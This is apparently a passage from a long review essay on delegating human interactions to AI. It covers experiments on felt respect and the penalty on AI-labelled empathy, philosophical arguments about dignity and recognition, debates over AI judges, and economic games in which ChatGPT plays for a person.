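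Comments on the AI itself conflicted. Two workers whom it had turned down differed on whether respect meant noticing who they were or ignoring it. One wrote, "I am just a number not a human to it," while the other called the algorithm respectful "because it takes no personal traits into account". Some patients also found the app attentive. One felt respected because "the AI app asked me appropriate questions about my symptoms". In the diagnosis stories, respectful treatment was the most common form of praise for both the app and the professional.

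About 13% of the points Bankins's participants made about the AI were that it could neither respect nor disrespect anyone, compared with 2% to 3% of their points about managers. For one item, participants rated whether the AI algorithm had treated the worker with dignity, and someone who thinks software can't do that may give a low score without feeling insulted. The items also referred only to the manager or the AI, not to the company that chose between them, so they didn't measure any disrespect in the decision to delegate.

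### When nobody explains

An unexplained refusal seems to offend people more when it comes from a person. In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare workers to imagine that a person or an automated system had refused their request for leave. Some got no explanation, and others got one that appealed to equality or equity. Overall, participants rated the person higher for interpersonal justice and voice, and the system higher for consistency. Leaving out the explanation lowered the person's ratings for informational justice but not the system's.

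The comments that Bankins and colleagues collected support this. Lack of explanation made up 6.3% of the points about managers' refusals and 2.5% of those about the AI's. This is probably because people expect a manager to be able to explain a decision and take silence as a sign that the manager did not make the effort, whereas they expected less of software in 2021. Now that AI can discuss a decision at length, people may come to see a missing explanation as the employer's choice.

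Henning and Langenbach's letters seem to contradict this, because specific reasons helped automated decisions more than officials' decisions. But their participants rated the fairness of the decision as a whole, while Schlicker's result is about how well the decision-maker explained it. Someone may accept that a machine gives no explanation and still doubt that its decision was right. Schlicker's study also had only around 35 people in each of its six groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of explanations from the automated system.

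### Feeling heard until the label appears

Other messages convey no decision, and recipients value them as signs of attention or care. AI writes such messages well, which gives it an advantage it lacks in hiring. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives, then read a reply written either by a person or by Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Each reply was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, regardless of which had written it. Participants felt more heard when AI had written the reply, but less heard when the label said it had. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that when the labels were truthful, the advantage of the better text and the penalty for the AI label roughly cancelled out.

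*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the penalty in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but people who believed that another participant had written theirs found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants were also willing to wait considerably longer for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's immediately.

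Participants doubted more that the writer shared their feelings and cared when they thought an AI had written to them, and these doubts made up much of the penalty. People who expected a human reply also found less empathy in it the more they thought AI had helped to write it.

The main result has held up with a newer model. Zhao's *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, from December 2025, repeated the first study with 272 participants and replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found a somewhat larger penalty of 0.47 standard deviations. The penalty was significant for shared feeling and caring, but not for understanding. Suspicion that AI had helped a human writer made no significant difference this time. Zhao wonders whether people have become more tolerant of such help, although the smaller sample could equally explain the lack of a significant effect.

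Experiments have found a smaller penalty when people judge messages to somebody else. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed 641 participants advice to a friend facing a break-up, written by people or by GPT-4. The AI's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, a difference that did not meet the study's strict standard for significance. Participants rated the AI's advice higher than the human-written advice under either label. The onlookers in the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

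The label may therefore matter more to the person who asked for comfort than to a bystander who is only judging the quality of the text. The evidence is mixed, since an experiment by Osborne and Bailey that Festor and colleagues review found a penalty among people evaluating advice. If the difference is real, though, studies of bystanders will underestimate how much an applicant or a friend minds the label.

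Doctors who let AI draft their replies to patients face the same trade-off, since AI may improve the text but make patients welcome it less. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared AI and physician answers to questions from an online forum. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and rated them more empathetic. But these judges were not the patients, and they did not know which answers AI had written. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had even partly produced it. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes a stronger view, held by some writers on medical care, that empathy benefits patients medically only if they sense real feeling in the person caring for them. If that is right, a warmer AI draft may help a patient less than a short note the doctor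 clearly wrote.

### Choosing a person, then preferring the machine's reply

People's choice of who replies to them depends on more than the quality of the message. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants pick the source of each reply and always labelled it truthfully. Across four studies, participants chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

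In the last study, 148 people described six good and bad experiences and chose whether a person or AI would reply to each. Those who had chosen both at least once later received one reply from each, to experiences for which they had chosen that source. The AI's replies again scored higher, by about a quarter of a point on the scale. This comparison favors AI a little, because people may have chosen it for the problems they thought it would handle well. The human replies also came from strangers whom the researchers had paid to write, and few people want an apology or condolences from a stranger.

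*AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of this research, reports the same combination of better-rated text, a penalty for the AI label and a continuing preference for people. However, most of these experiments are limited as evidence about one-sided delegation because the AI that replied was not acting on anyone's behalf. Once participants learned that an AI had written the reply, they could no longer attribute it to a person who might have cared about them. A friend who sends an AI-written apology may still care about the recipient.

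### What is missing from an AI-written apology

Suppose Anna forgets Ben's birthday dinner and sends him an apology. Ben finds it thoughtful until he learns that an AI wrote it. Like the event-plan apology, it then counts as weaker evidence of its sender's character, but that doesn't explain why AI authorship weakens the evidence.

One explanation is that Anna put no effort into the message. Someone who spends an hour on a letter shows that they think the recipient is worth an hour, which they can't show with text that takes seconds. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this. In their second study, each extra point participants gave a reply for effort tended to come with one more point for empathy if a human wrote it, but only about 0.6 if an AI did. However, participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, even though they knew which replies came from the AI.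 They may have been judging the length and polish of the text, or answering an odd question as best they could. Either way, their preference for people did not come from seeing more effort in what people wrote.

Greeting cards also don't fit this explanation well. Choosing one takes a few minutes and a stranger wrote the verse, yet Ben would have been glad of a birthday card from Anna. More effort doesn't always help, either. If Anna had spent the whole evening having the AI try different versions to find the one most likely to persuade him, Ben might well think worse of her. Effort seems to matter to him as evidence of what she was thinking about.

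Another explanation is that nobody attended to Ben. AI messages can seem closely attentive even when they follow a template. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compares 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, and finds that a single sequence of moves, such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing the problem, fits 83% to 90% of the AI replies. In a separate set of replies, it fitted 60% to 83%. Human replies varied more. A recipient can't notice the template from one message, but might after receiving AI-written apologies from several friends.

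It also matters whose attention the recipient gets. A manager might ask a secretary to write to an employee whose father has died. The secretary asks colleagues about the father, thinks hard about what to say and writes a fine letter, which the manager signs unread. The secretary has attended to the employee with some care, but the employee would still feel slighted on learning how the letter was written, because the signature implied that the manager had thought about them.

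By the same reasoning, Ben needs to know how much of the thinking Anna did. She may have told the AI exactly what she had done and why it would hurt him, then corrected what it wrote. Or she may have typed "apologise for missing dinner" and let the AI work out that he had probably sat waiting for her. The two messages could be identical. The label "written with AI" applies to both, so Ben can no longer infer Anna's attention from her words, but he also can't conclude that she gave the message no thought. This fits the finding by Rubin and colleagues that people discounted a human reply more heavily the more AI help they suspected.

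The remaining explanation is that the feeling in the message is not Anna's. The experiments by Rubin's team and Zhao give this some support, since people doubted an AI's feeling and concern more than its understanding. But in those experiments any feeling could only have been the AI's, whereas Anna may really be sorry. People often express real feelings in borrowed words, as they do when they send a greeting card, and some turn to AI because they care and cannot find the words. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people express more empathy to others who wanted support. The gains were greatest among those who had found this difficult.

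Ben might also be mistaken about Anna, since whether she feels remorse does not depend on what he concludes from the label. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues more generally that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient believes about it. A parent's concern for a child, for example, is worth something even if the child doubts it.

An apology does require more of its sender than a birthday card. It has to acknowledge a particular wrong, and Anna cannot fully mean a sentence about how Ben must have felt in the restaurant if she has never thought about it. A sincere apology therefore requires some attention, and effort is one of the few signs of attention that Ben can see. Of the three explanations, Anna's own lack of attention thus accounts for the most. It explains why a printed verse is enough for a birthday, why the secretary's hard work does not save the letter,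 and why heavy use of AI need not spoil an apology that Anna has thought through.

Institutions rarely offer this kind of attention even when people do the work. A call-centre employee who phones a late borrower may have to read "I'm sorry to hear that" from a script, whether or not they are sorry. The employee spends time on the call, but the script lets them do little about what they hear. An AI that can change a repayment plan because of a hospital stay may give the borrower more individual consideration. But the borrower would lose the chance of an employee being moved by their story and departing from the script, or passing the story on to someone with more discretion. Even if the AI speaks warmly, the borrower loses much more when it replaces a loan officer who knew them and could decide the case.

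## Dignity: whether delegation can wrong someone who does not mind

People use the word dignity for two different things. Felt dignity is a person's sense that others treat them as someone who counts, and questionnaires such as Colquitt's measure something close to it. Dignity as a moral status is the standing that everyone has simply as a person, whether or not others honour it. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, observe that philosophers and lawyers have in recent decades mostly connected dignity with the intrinsic value of each person. Felt dignity can change within an afternoon, but the moral status does not change even when someone violates it. A guard who humiliates a prisoner violates the prisoner's dignity but does not reduce it. An applicant can therefore leave an AI interview feeling respected and still have a complaint they know nothing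 about, or leave feeling insulted and have no good complaint.

If delegation could hurt only people's sense of being treated with dignity, a delegator could fix the problem by making its AI more pleasant. But if dignity is also a status that people have regardless of how they feel, and delegation can violate it, a pleasant AI might only hide the wrong. Philosophers disagree about what this status consists of, and so about what would violate it.

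### Using people as means

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, published in 1785, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A customer who phones a shop to ask about stock uses the worker as a means of getting information, and the worker uses customers as a means of earning a living. Neither wrongs the other, because neither treats the other merely as a means. The customer would wrong the worker by acting as if only the worker's usefulness mattered, for example by lying to get an item put aside.

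Pauline Kleingeld (2020) interprets Kant's ban on using people merely as means as a constraint on how an agent reasons when using others. If she is right, the delegator's reasoning matters as well as what the AI does. Suppose two lenders buy the same AI software to call borrowers. One refuses to pressure borrowers in ways they would object to if they understood them, even when doing so would bring in more money. The other will do whatever raises repayments, and has found that courtesy works best. Borrowers get the same polite call from both, but the second lender uses them merely as a means, because it would drop the courtesy as soon as threats brought in more money. It would wrong them in the same way if it employed people to make the calls. A call that no borrower minds can therefore violate the ban, though not because an AI made it.

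Lawyers, especially in Germany, use a related test called the object formula, which prohibits treating a person as a mere object. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), nobody has yet worked out how to apply such ideas to the risks of AI. Consent is one difficulty because people may not know what they are agreeing to, particularly when they don't know the criteria for a decision. An applicant who ticks a box to accept an AI interview knows that software will score them but doesn't know what it will score, and refusing may rule them out for the job.

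### The standing to make a claim

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone's character or abilities. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. An employer that rejects an applicant may have little appraisal respect for their work but still owes them recognition respect.

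Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains what recognising a person involves with the example of someone standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. That would give him a reason to move, but anyone else who could relieve the pain would have the same reason, and you might convey it as well by whimpering as by speaking. Or you could demand that he move. If he accepts your demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal, because it depends on people being able to address claims to each other and hold each other to account. When people do this, they take up what he calls the second-person standpoint.

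Darwall also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet because he accepts a rule against it, but who denies that anyone is entitled to demand this of him. In Darwall's view, the man does not respect people as persons, even though he hurts no one.

Good behaviour therefore does not prove recognition. Suppose a borrower asks a lender's AI not to phone her at work, and the calls stop. She cannot tell from this alone whether the lender stopped them because it accepts that she is entitled to make that demand or because it has found that people rarely pay after a call at work.

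### Having a view of one's own

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron finds a similar idea of dignity in the way courts work. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he argues that a legal system needs hearings as well as rules. At a hearing, both sides present evidence and arguments to an impartial tribunal, which must consider them and respond to them in the reasons for its decision. Applying a rule to a human being, he writes, is not like "deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". A defendant, unlike a house, has a view of what happened and of how the rule applies, and a court that ignores that view fails to respect the defendant.

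Waldron holds that people are owed a hearing regardless of its effect on their trust or sense of fairness. On this view, a court that skipped the hearing would wrong even a defendant who was glad to avoid the trouble.

In his Tanner Lectures, Waldron (2009) traces modern dignity to the older dignity of rank. Societies once reserved certain kinds of respect for the nobility, and he argues that human dignity extends that rank to everyone. A nobleman could insist on being consulted about affairs of state, for example, and the vote now gives every citizen a share of that right. Delegation could violate dignity in this sense by dividing people into ranks again. A bank that has an AI phone ordinary borrowers about late payments, but has a manager phone its wealthy clients, marks the ordinary borrowers as people of lower standing, even if the AI is more patient than the manager.

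Michael Rosen, a philosopher who responded to the lectures, doubts that reflecting on the law can resolve moral disagreements about dignity, because he finds too much conflict and confusion in the law. Waldron reports a supporting example. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as its test for discrimination because it had come to find it "confusing and difficult to apply".

It is also uncertain how far an account of courts applies to private delegators. Defendants have no choice about appearing before a court that can imprison them, whereas an applicant can usually apply elsewhere, and a shop worker who answers a customer's AI can usually end the call. A borrower already in debt is closer to a defendant, since she cannot simply walk away from the lender.

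### The recognition argument

These ideas of dignity suggest an argument that delegation can wrong the counterpart however well the AI behaves.

1. Whoever exercises power over a person, or asks something of them, owes that person recognition.
2. Only a being that can grasp a person's claims and answer to them can give recognition.
3. An AI delegate cannot do this.
4. A delegator that leaves the interaction to an AI therefore withholds what it owes.

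None of the steps depends on how the counterpart feels, so if the argument works, it also applies to counterparts who do not mind. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka defends a narrower version that covers high-stakes decisions, especially by people who already have duties to those they decide about, such as judges and doctors. She argues that a person sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for them and takes responsibility for it. She thinks this would be true even if human experts agreed with everything the AI decided.

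If recognition only means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, it is hard to deny that people owe it to each other, but this duty leaves open how the delegator should fulfil it. Few passengers who buy from a ticket machine think the railway owes them a conversation. An argument that rules out AI delegates needs the stronger claim that recognition must take place in the encounter itself, which is plausible for imposing a life sentence but not for selling a train ticket. Susienka's version avoids this objection by concentrating on grave decisions and existing duties. However, it gives less support to a job applicant, to whom the employer may have no prior connection.

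Darwall's example of the man who keeps off people's feet shows that following a good rule isn't enough for recognition, which supports the premise that recognition requires a being that can grasp claims and answer to them. Organisations are a problem for this premise, because customers make claims on a bank and hold it to account even though it has no mind of its own to grasp their claims. If a bank can recognise its customers at all, it does so through a combination of people and rules, and the part that speaks to the customer may not need to do all the recognising.

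Susienka argues that an AI cannot give recognition because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share people's embodied, vulnerable life, which can give rise to compassion. She adds that an AI draws its conclusions from data about other people, so someone who deserves a judgment about their own case gets "a report about people like me".

The complaint about data is weaker than it looks, because a conversational AI can also use what the applicant tells it, and human managers too judge applicants partly by what similar employees have been like. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) objects more precisely that the output of AI judges is based on correlations and not on the rationales that a valid judgment requires. If that is true of a lender's AI, the explanation it gives for refusing a repayment plan may have nothing to do with why it refused, in which case a borrower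 who rebuts the explanation won't change the decision. But people also make up reasons after the fact, and researchers can test how far an AI's stated reasons affect its decisions.

It is harder to see how an AI could answer to someone. It can admit a mistake and correct it, but it has no money to compensate the borrower and no job to lose. Susienka adds that even if an AI could take moral responsibility, it lacks the obligations that people have to each other, so we should still ask whether to hand it decisions. But a doctor also has no special obligations to a colleague's patients until she takes over their care. Susienka would need to explain why a capable AI could not acquire obligations by taking on a role in the same way.

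### Recognition through the set-up

A delegator might recognise its counterparts through the way it sets up the delegation, even if the AI itself cannot recognise anyone. The duty belongs to the delegator, and people often fulfil duties through things that have no understanding. For example, a landlord who has thought carefully about a tenant's difficulties can show this in a letter.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes what such a set-up could include. It argues that a decision that could seriously harm someone should follow "respectful deliberation" about their particular circumstances, though respecting their dignity does not always mean deciding in their favour. Before applying a rule drawn from data, the decision-maker should rule out that the person is an exception, taking more care when more is at stake. A lender could instruct its AI to look for signs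 that a borrower's case is unusual and pass such cases to an employee with the power to decide them.

A set-up can show disrespect. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) compares AI systems with hostile architecture, such as benches that nobody can lie down on. The disrespect comes from the designers, who showed how little they cared about homeless people. The paper also cites machine vision that fails to recognise people with dark skin as human. Designers can presumably express respect through what they build too.

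However, a delegator designs its system before it hears what people have to say. Suppose a borrower tells the AI that an employee at the lender's own branch advised her to skip a payment. The AI can give her the lender's answer only if the lender foresaw this kind of claim and decided how to treat it. Otherwise, nobody at the lender has considered her claim, and the AI can only improvise or repeat itself. A delegator can therefore give recognition in advance for the claims it anticipates, but it needs a way to pass the rest to someone who can answer them. A lender that provides no such way fails all its borrowers, including those who never need it, much as a state without appeal courts fails citizens who never go to court. In this respect, delegation can wrong someone who is happy with the call.

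Another reply to the recognition argument is that institutions already treat people impersonally and that this is often good. Tax offices use forms to assess millions of people their staff have never met. Some universities hide students' names from examiners so that everyone is treated the same. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher on whose work Waldron draws, believed that governing people by clear, published rules itself respects their dignity, because it assumes they are responsible agents who can understand and follow the rules.

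Unlike a form, though, an AI delegate talks, so people may treat it in ways they normally reserve for each other. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that chatbots encourage people to treat them as moral agents, even though chatbots lack the capacities that mutual respect requires. It concludes that people who do so act against their own dignity. For example, a borrower who apologises to a lender's AI for paying late and begs it to understand would be showing respect to something that cannot return it.

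This argument is strongest when nobody at the lender will learn what she said and nothing she says can affect the result. If her account reaches an employee, or changes the plan under a policy the lender stands behind, she is addressing the lender through its AI, as she might in a letter. Politeness alone also seems a poor sign of lost self-respect, since someone can thank a satnav out of habit without lowering themselves.

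### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, object to AI judges because they hold that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way. A juror deciding whether a neighbour drove dangerously knows that other neighbours could one day judge her. This encourages her to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and it makes the verdict an act of self-government by equals. An AI has no such exposure, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their objection does not depend on how accurate an AI is or what it can understand.

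In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that being able to change places with the accused makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. An AI can follow a lenient rule, but mercy seems to involve sparing someone the rules would punish.

The argument also applies to some private delegators. A manager who interviews applicants has been an applicant and may be one again. A call-centre worker on a modest wage may have missed a payment herself, so she is more likely than the lender's directors to know what the borrower is going through. The argument hardly applies to a customer whose AI phones a shop, because the customer isn't judging anybody.

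One difficulty is that human judges rarely change places with the people before them. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and no adult judge will ever be a defendant in a juvenile court. If being liable in principle is enough, it is unclear why that would make a judge more sympathetic. If the liability has to be real, many human judges don't have it either. Judges may also show mercy most readily to people who remind them of themselves, which would be unfair to everyone else. Claudy's participants who expected a human to be biased against them had a similar reason for choosing an AI.

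Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility matters only because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. Suppose its purpose is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would not accept for themselves. Although an AI judge would never stand trial, citizens could achieve this by setting its sentencing rules through their representatives, because they could be tried under those rules themselves.

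Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, takes a position between the two. He thinks the debate about AI judges has focused too much on whether their decisions would be legally correct, and too little on explainability, answerability and reciprocity. But he does not think these concerns show that AI can never properly replace a judge. Role-reversibility is therefore better seen as a reason to keep human judges in some settings, above all criminal trials, than as a general objection to delegation.

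### An attentive AI and a bored official

Suppose two tenants appeal against a cut to their housing benefit. An AI hears one appeal. It asks about an unusual payment, learns that it was a loan from the tenant's sister, and checks whether that matters under the rules. An official hears the other appeal. He reads questions from a script without looking up and has no authority to depart from it. Both tenants lose, and both decisions are correct.

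If recognition has to come from a human being, only the second tenant could have received it. But the official's ability to recognise her did her no good, because the official did not use it. Her experience was much closer to the inspection of a dilapidated house than the first tenant's was.

A defender of the recognition argument could answer that the second tenant can at least hold the official to account. If she says "Look at me when you tell me that", he ought to respond, and he might feel ashamed. The first tenant has nobody in the room to say it to. That difference is real, but it matters little while the official's employer forbids him to act on what he hears. It matters more that the first tenant's agency lets the facts of a case affect the decision, while the second tenant's agency hires a human being and makes him behave like a machine. Anyone who objects to delegation on grounds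 of dignity should object at least as strongly to the script.

### An AI that nobody could detect

Suppose a borrower talks to "Sam", who sounds concerned and agrees to a reasonable plan. She never finds out that Sam is an AI. If indignity were only a feeling, she could not have suffered any, since the call felt exactly as it would have with a kind employee.

Most people accept that someone can be wronged without noticing. A man who secretly reads his flatmate's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out. If they are right, the borrower may have been wronged even though she was content. But the wrong may lie in the deception rather than the delegation. To separate the two, we can imagine that the AI told her at the start what it was and then said everything else that Sam said. If she would then have no grounds for complaint, the lender wronged her by misleading her.

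For many borrowers, probably no wrong would remain, since the lender agreed to a fair plan and the borrower knew whom she was dealing with. A wrong might remain if she had told Sam about her divorce because she wanted another person to understand. But once she knows that Sam is an AI, she can decide for herself whether to talk about it.

Suppose instead that an employee wears an earpiece and repeats whatever an AI tells him, without thinking about the borrower at all. She is right to believe she is talking to a human, and he deceives her only about whose words they are. Yet he gives her no more recognition than Sam did. If learning about the earpiece would trouble her as much as learning about the AI in the original example, then she wanted someone's attention, not merely a human voice.

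### Someone who would be ashamed to tell a person

A man has fallen behind on a loan because he gambles. The lender offers him a choice between an employee and an AI, and he chooses the AI because he could not bear to tell a person about the gambling. The recognition argument seems to imply that the lender would withhold something from him by doing what he asked.

On Darwall's account the problem is easily solved, because someone with a right can release others from the duty it places on them, as when an injured person lets the other driver off paying for the damage. If the lender owes the borrower a human listener, the borrower can release it from that duty, and by accepting his choice the lender treats him as someone with the authority to make it. Insisting on an employee for the sake of his dignity would humiliate him. Susienka makes a similar concession, and would not stop people who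 have experienced biased courts from having an AI judge if they wanted one.

Kant's theory is less accommodating, because it includes duties to oneself that a person cannot waive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that Kant thought people could treat even themselves merely as means, for example by lying. But the entry adds that it is difficult to see how, on Kant's account, breaking these duties amounts to using oneself merely as a means. It would be even harder to show that a man who wants to arrange his repayments in private is using himself that way. Van der Rijt and colleagues' argument about self-respect would apply to him only if he treated the AI as a fellow moral agent, and he chose it because he thinks it isn't one.

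His reasons for preferring the AI still matter. If he avoids the lender's employees because they sneered at him last time, he has given up on getting their respect rather than waived his claim to it, and with the AI in place, the lender no longer has to treat him better. His choice also counts for less if talking to an employee would mean waiting three weeks, or if he does not know that the lender will keep a recording of what he tells the AI.

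### What fairness ratings can show about dignity

High ratings cannot show that a delegator has respected someone's status. In Chen's experiments, for example, nominal human oversight raised ratings, but such oversight gives the person concerned almost no recognition. Susienka similarly doubts that adding a human supervisor would address her concern, because supervisors are under pressure to go along with the AI's suggestions.

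Low ratings cannot establish that delegation wrongs people, because the feeling of insult might come only from unfamiliarity. People who once found answering machines rude may have grown used to them. If the same is true of AI delegates, complaints should fade with use, whatever the delegates are like. But if people are objecting to something that matters morally, their complaints should depend on features that habit does not change, such as whether anyone can act on what they tell the delegate. Researchers could test this by following the same people over several years while varying those features.

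Even that would not settle the moral question, because people get used to real indignities. Servants in some great houses had to turn and face the wall when the family passed, and many of them presumably stopped minding. A complaint can also persist without being justified, as when generations of patients objected to women doctors. Whether a complaint is justified depends on the reasons for and against it, not on how long it lasts.

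Ratings are better evidence about what delegation expresses. Some acts are insulting only by convention, such as refusing a handshake. If most applicants think an AI interview means the employer does not value them, an employer that knows this and uses one without explanation conveys that message, whatever it intended. The survey findings on felt respect therefore give employers a moral reason to take care, though that reason would weaken as the convention changed. Ratings also show what people want, and anyone who respects them should take that into account. But ratings cannot show what people are entitled to, so a lender could not justify a system without appeals by pointing to satisfied customers.

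### Delegation as no special wrong

Delegation to AI may never be wrong in itself, and every convincing complaint about it may concern a wrong that people also commit without AI. We can test this by removing the faults from the lender's call one at a time. The lender tells the borrower that she is talking to an AI. The terms are fair, and the AI takes account of what she says. An employee deals with anything the AI cannot handle, and she can choose to speak to one from the start. The lender accepts responsibility for whatever the AI agrees to. The borrower could still object that nobody at the lender thought about her that day, but it is not obvious that a lender owes its customers this attention, and she would not make the same complaint about a bank that paid her bills automatically.

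Sparks and Jayaram (2022) make a positive case for delegation in *Rule by Automation*, arguing that governments can make people freer and more equal by using automated systems to avoid the need for human discretion. They draw on theories in which freedom and equality mean the absence of domination and hierarchy between people. A claimant who depends on an official's discretion has reason to flatter him and hide her irritation, even if he is kind, because he could always decide otherwise. A system that applies the same rules to everyone frees her from having to please anybody. On this view, the human encounter that defenders of the recognition argument value is often between someone with power and someone without it. Huq (2020) adds a legal doubt about the case against automation, noting in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right that critics want.

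This case is strongest for systems that follow fixed, public rules. A lender's AI that bargains over repayments has discretion of its own, so the borrower may still have to find out what it responds well to. The lender can also change the AI's instructions overnight. The borrower then depends on the goodwill of the lender instead of an employee, and the lender's decisions are harder to see. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge another way to understand relational theories of freedom and equality. If equality requires people to take each other seriously as well as avoid dominating each other, removing the official does not achieve it.

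Still, the view that delegation is no special wrong seems right for most commercial and administrative dealings. If a delegator is honest, fair and answerable, it is hard to say what else it owes someone who is renewing a parking permit or agreeing a repayment plan. The exceptions are cases in which part of what someone is owed is a particular person's response. Anna's apology to Ben is one, because it needs her own attention even if she tells him that an AI wrote it. Susienka's prisoner may be in a similar position. A community that locks someone up for life arguably owes him a correct sentence imposed by someone who has faced what it would do to him.

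## Trust and cooperation with someone represented by an AI

People may treat someone worse for delegating to an AI, even when the delegation does them no wrong. Fairness ratings are a poor guide to this behavior, since someone can rate a call as cold and still agree to the same deal. Players in economic games win or lose real money through their choices, so researchers can measure how much less people give, trust or cooperate when an AI stands in for the other player.

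### Five games with ChatGPT on one side

In Dvorak and colleagues' Ultimatum Game, the proposer had 10 units of money to divide. In their Trust Game, both players started with 5 units, and the sender could pass 2 of them to the receiver. If the sender did, the experimenters tripled the 2 units to 6, and the receiver could return as many of the 6 as they liked. Passing the money increased the pair's total, but the sender gained only if the receiver returned more than 2 units.

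In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get 5, they get 5 | You get 1, they get 8 |
| Defect | You get 8, they get 1 | You get 3, they get 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn only 3 each, while two cooperators earn 5 each. The Stag Hunt offers the same two choices, but two cooperators earn 8 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator earns only 5. In the Coordination Game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

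The experiment had 3,552 participants, 647 of whom did not play but tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. ChatGPT's decisions came from an early version from January 2023, and the person it represented kept the earnings from its decisions. The table compares how players treated a person with how they treated ChatGPT when they knew which they faced.

| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
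|---|---|---|
| Trust Game: passed the money on | 74% | 62% |
| Trust Game: units returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination Game: picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum Game: units offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Players who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not. Older players reacted less strongly than younger ones.

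Making the AI more like the person it represented did not help either. Some players first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as someone with those answers might. On an index that combined all of a player's decisions, with higher values for choices that raise payoffs, people facing a personalised AI scored 0.66 and those facing an ordinary one scored 0.65. They thought the personalised AI came closer to what its user would have done, but their average rating was only 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4. An assistant that had handled its user's affairs for years might do better.

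The fall in trust is less consistent with other research than the fall in generosity. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. People were less generous and helpful towards artificial agents than towards humans, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but they were just as willing to take a risk on an agent, with a difference of only 0.02. In the Trust Game with ChatGPT, the fall from 74% to 62% is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is outside the margin of error of the 0.02 average.

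Results on trust varied considerably between studies, probably in part because people were trusting the agent to do different things. Someone may rely on a machine's judgement under uncertainty and still doubt that it will share money. Zhou and colleagues also found that people in oppositional interactions were more satisfied with an artificial partner than with a human one. A counterpart could therefore enjoy bargaining with an AI delegate and still offer it less.

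### When the AI might or might not be there

Under opaque delegation, players could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. They expected others to delegate, and people did delegate 41% of their decisions. If players had weighed up the two possibilities, their behaviour should have fallen between how they treated a person and how they treated ChatGPT. In the Trust Game, for example, a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT should have lowered the share who passed money on from 74% to about 69%.

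Players behaved in every game much as they did towards a person. They scored 0.71 on the payoff index, compared with 0.69 for players who knew they faced a human. The expected loss was small, perhaps 0.02 or 0.03, so the experiment could have missed it, but the estimated difference was in the opposite direction.

Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people in doubt act as if they are dealing with a human. Players may also not want to short-change a real person just to guard against the chance that they are facing an AI. The design could have contributed too, because players in the transparent version had to answer twice, which invited them to treat a person and ChatGPT differently. Players in the opaque version never had to compare the two.

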